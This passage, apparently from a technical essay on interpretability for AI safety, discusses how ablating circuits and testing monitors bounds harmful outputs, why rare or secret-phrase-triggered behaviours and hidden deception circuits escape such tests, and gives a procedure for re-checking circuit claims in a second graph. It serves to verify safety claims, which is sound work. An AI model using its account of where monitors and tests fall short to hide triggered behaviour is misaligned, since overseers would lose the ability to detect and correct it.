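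This reply works well for removal and monitoring, because engineers can test both directly. If they ablate a circuit and then see no harmful outputs on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use, they can be about 95% confident that the harm occurs on fewer than 0.03% of such prompts. This conclusion doesn't depend on a graph. Similarly, they can test a monitor by measuring the share of known harmful outputs it detects.

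But the conclusion covers only prompts like those in the test. The test would probably miss a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts or needs a secret phrase. Engineers could search for such cases with adversarial testing, but the circuit argument was meant to use knowledge of the mechanism to cover inputs that nobody had tried. An engineer who relies on the tested intervention cannot make that broader claim.

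The reply is less helpful for claims that a circuit is absent and for predictions about a model's behavior. Researchers who have found no deception circuit have nothing to ablate, and a prediction is useful only if it extends beyond the inputs already tested. Barez and colleagues note that interventions that work on one data set often work less well on related tasks, sometimes without visible warning. Even a well-tested change to a model therefore needs monitoring after release.

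### Testing a claim in a second graph

Some claims hold however an analyst draws the network, while others need new evidence.

| Claim | Does it carry over to another graph? |
|---|---|
| Replacing these activations with these values stops the harm on these prompts | Yes, if the other graph can express the same replacement |
| The model's accuracy is at least a proven bound | Yes |
| This set of components blocks every route to the harm | Yes from fine to coarse, but not always from coarse to fine |
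| This is the smallest circuit for the harm | Not necessarily |
| A search found no circuit for the harm | It requires a new search |

A blocking set in a fine graph remains one in a coarse graph if the analyst includes every coarse node that contains any of its parts. The reverse can fail when parts cancel. In the XOR network, for example, {v1} is a blocking set after an analyst merges v2 and v3, but not before.

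An analyst who doubts a claim can test it as follows:

1. State the claim as an experiment, including the activations to replace, the replacement values, the prompts and the expected output.
2. Choose a second graph in which the claim might fail. Splitting nodes can reveal separate routes, and merging them can reveal effects spread over many small parts. If only attention heads were removable, add MLP blocks. If the nodes are learned features, train another dictionary or use neurons.
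3. Repeat the original experiment in the second graph. A different result usually means that the replacement values have changed.
4. Keep the original circuit ablated and search the rest of the network for another way to produce the behaviour, using prompts designed to provoke it.
5. Find inputs for which the two graphs lead to different predictions, and run the unmodified model on them.

For the circuit {P}, the search with P ablated would find Q immediately, because the harm continues on the original test prompts. An analyst who started with R could split it into P and Q and learn that editing only part of R would be unsafe, although ablating all of it still works. To test a prediction based on P alone, the analyst would need a prompt that activates only Q. The analyst would predict safe behavior on that prompt, but the model would produce the harmful output.
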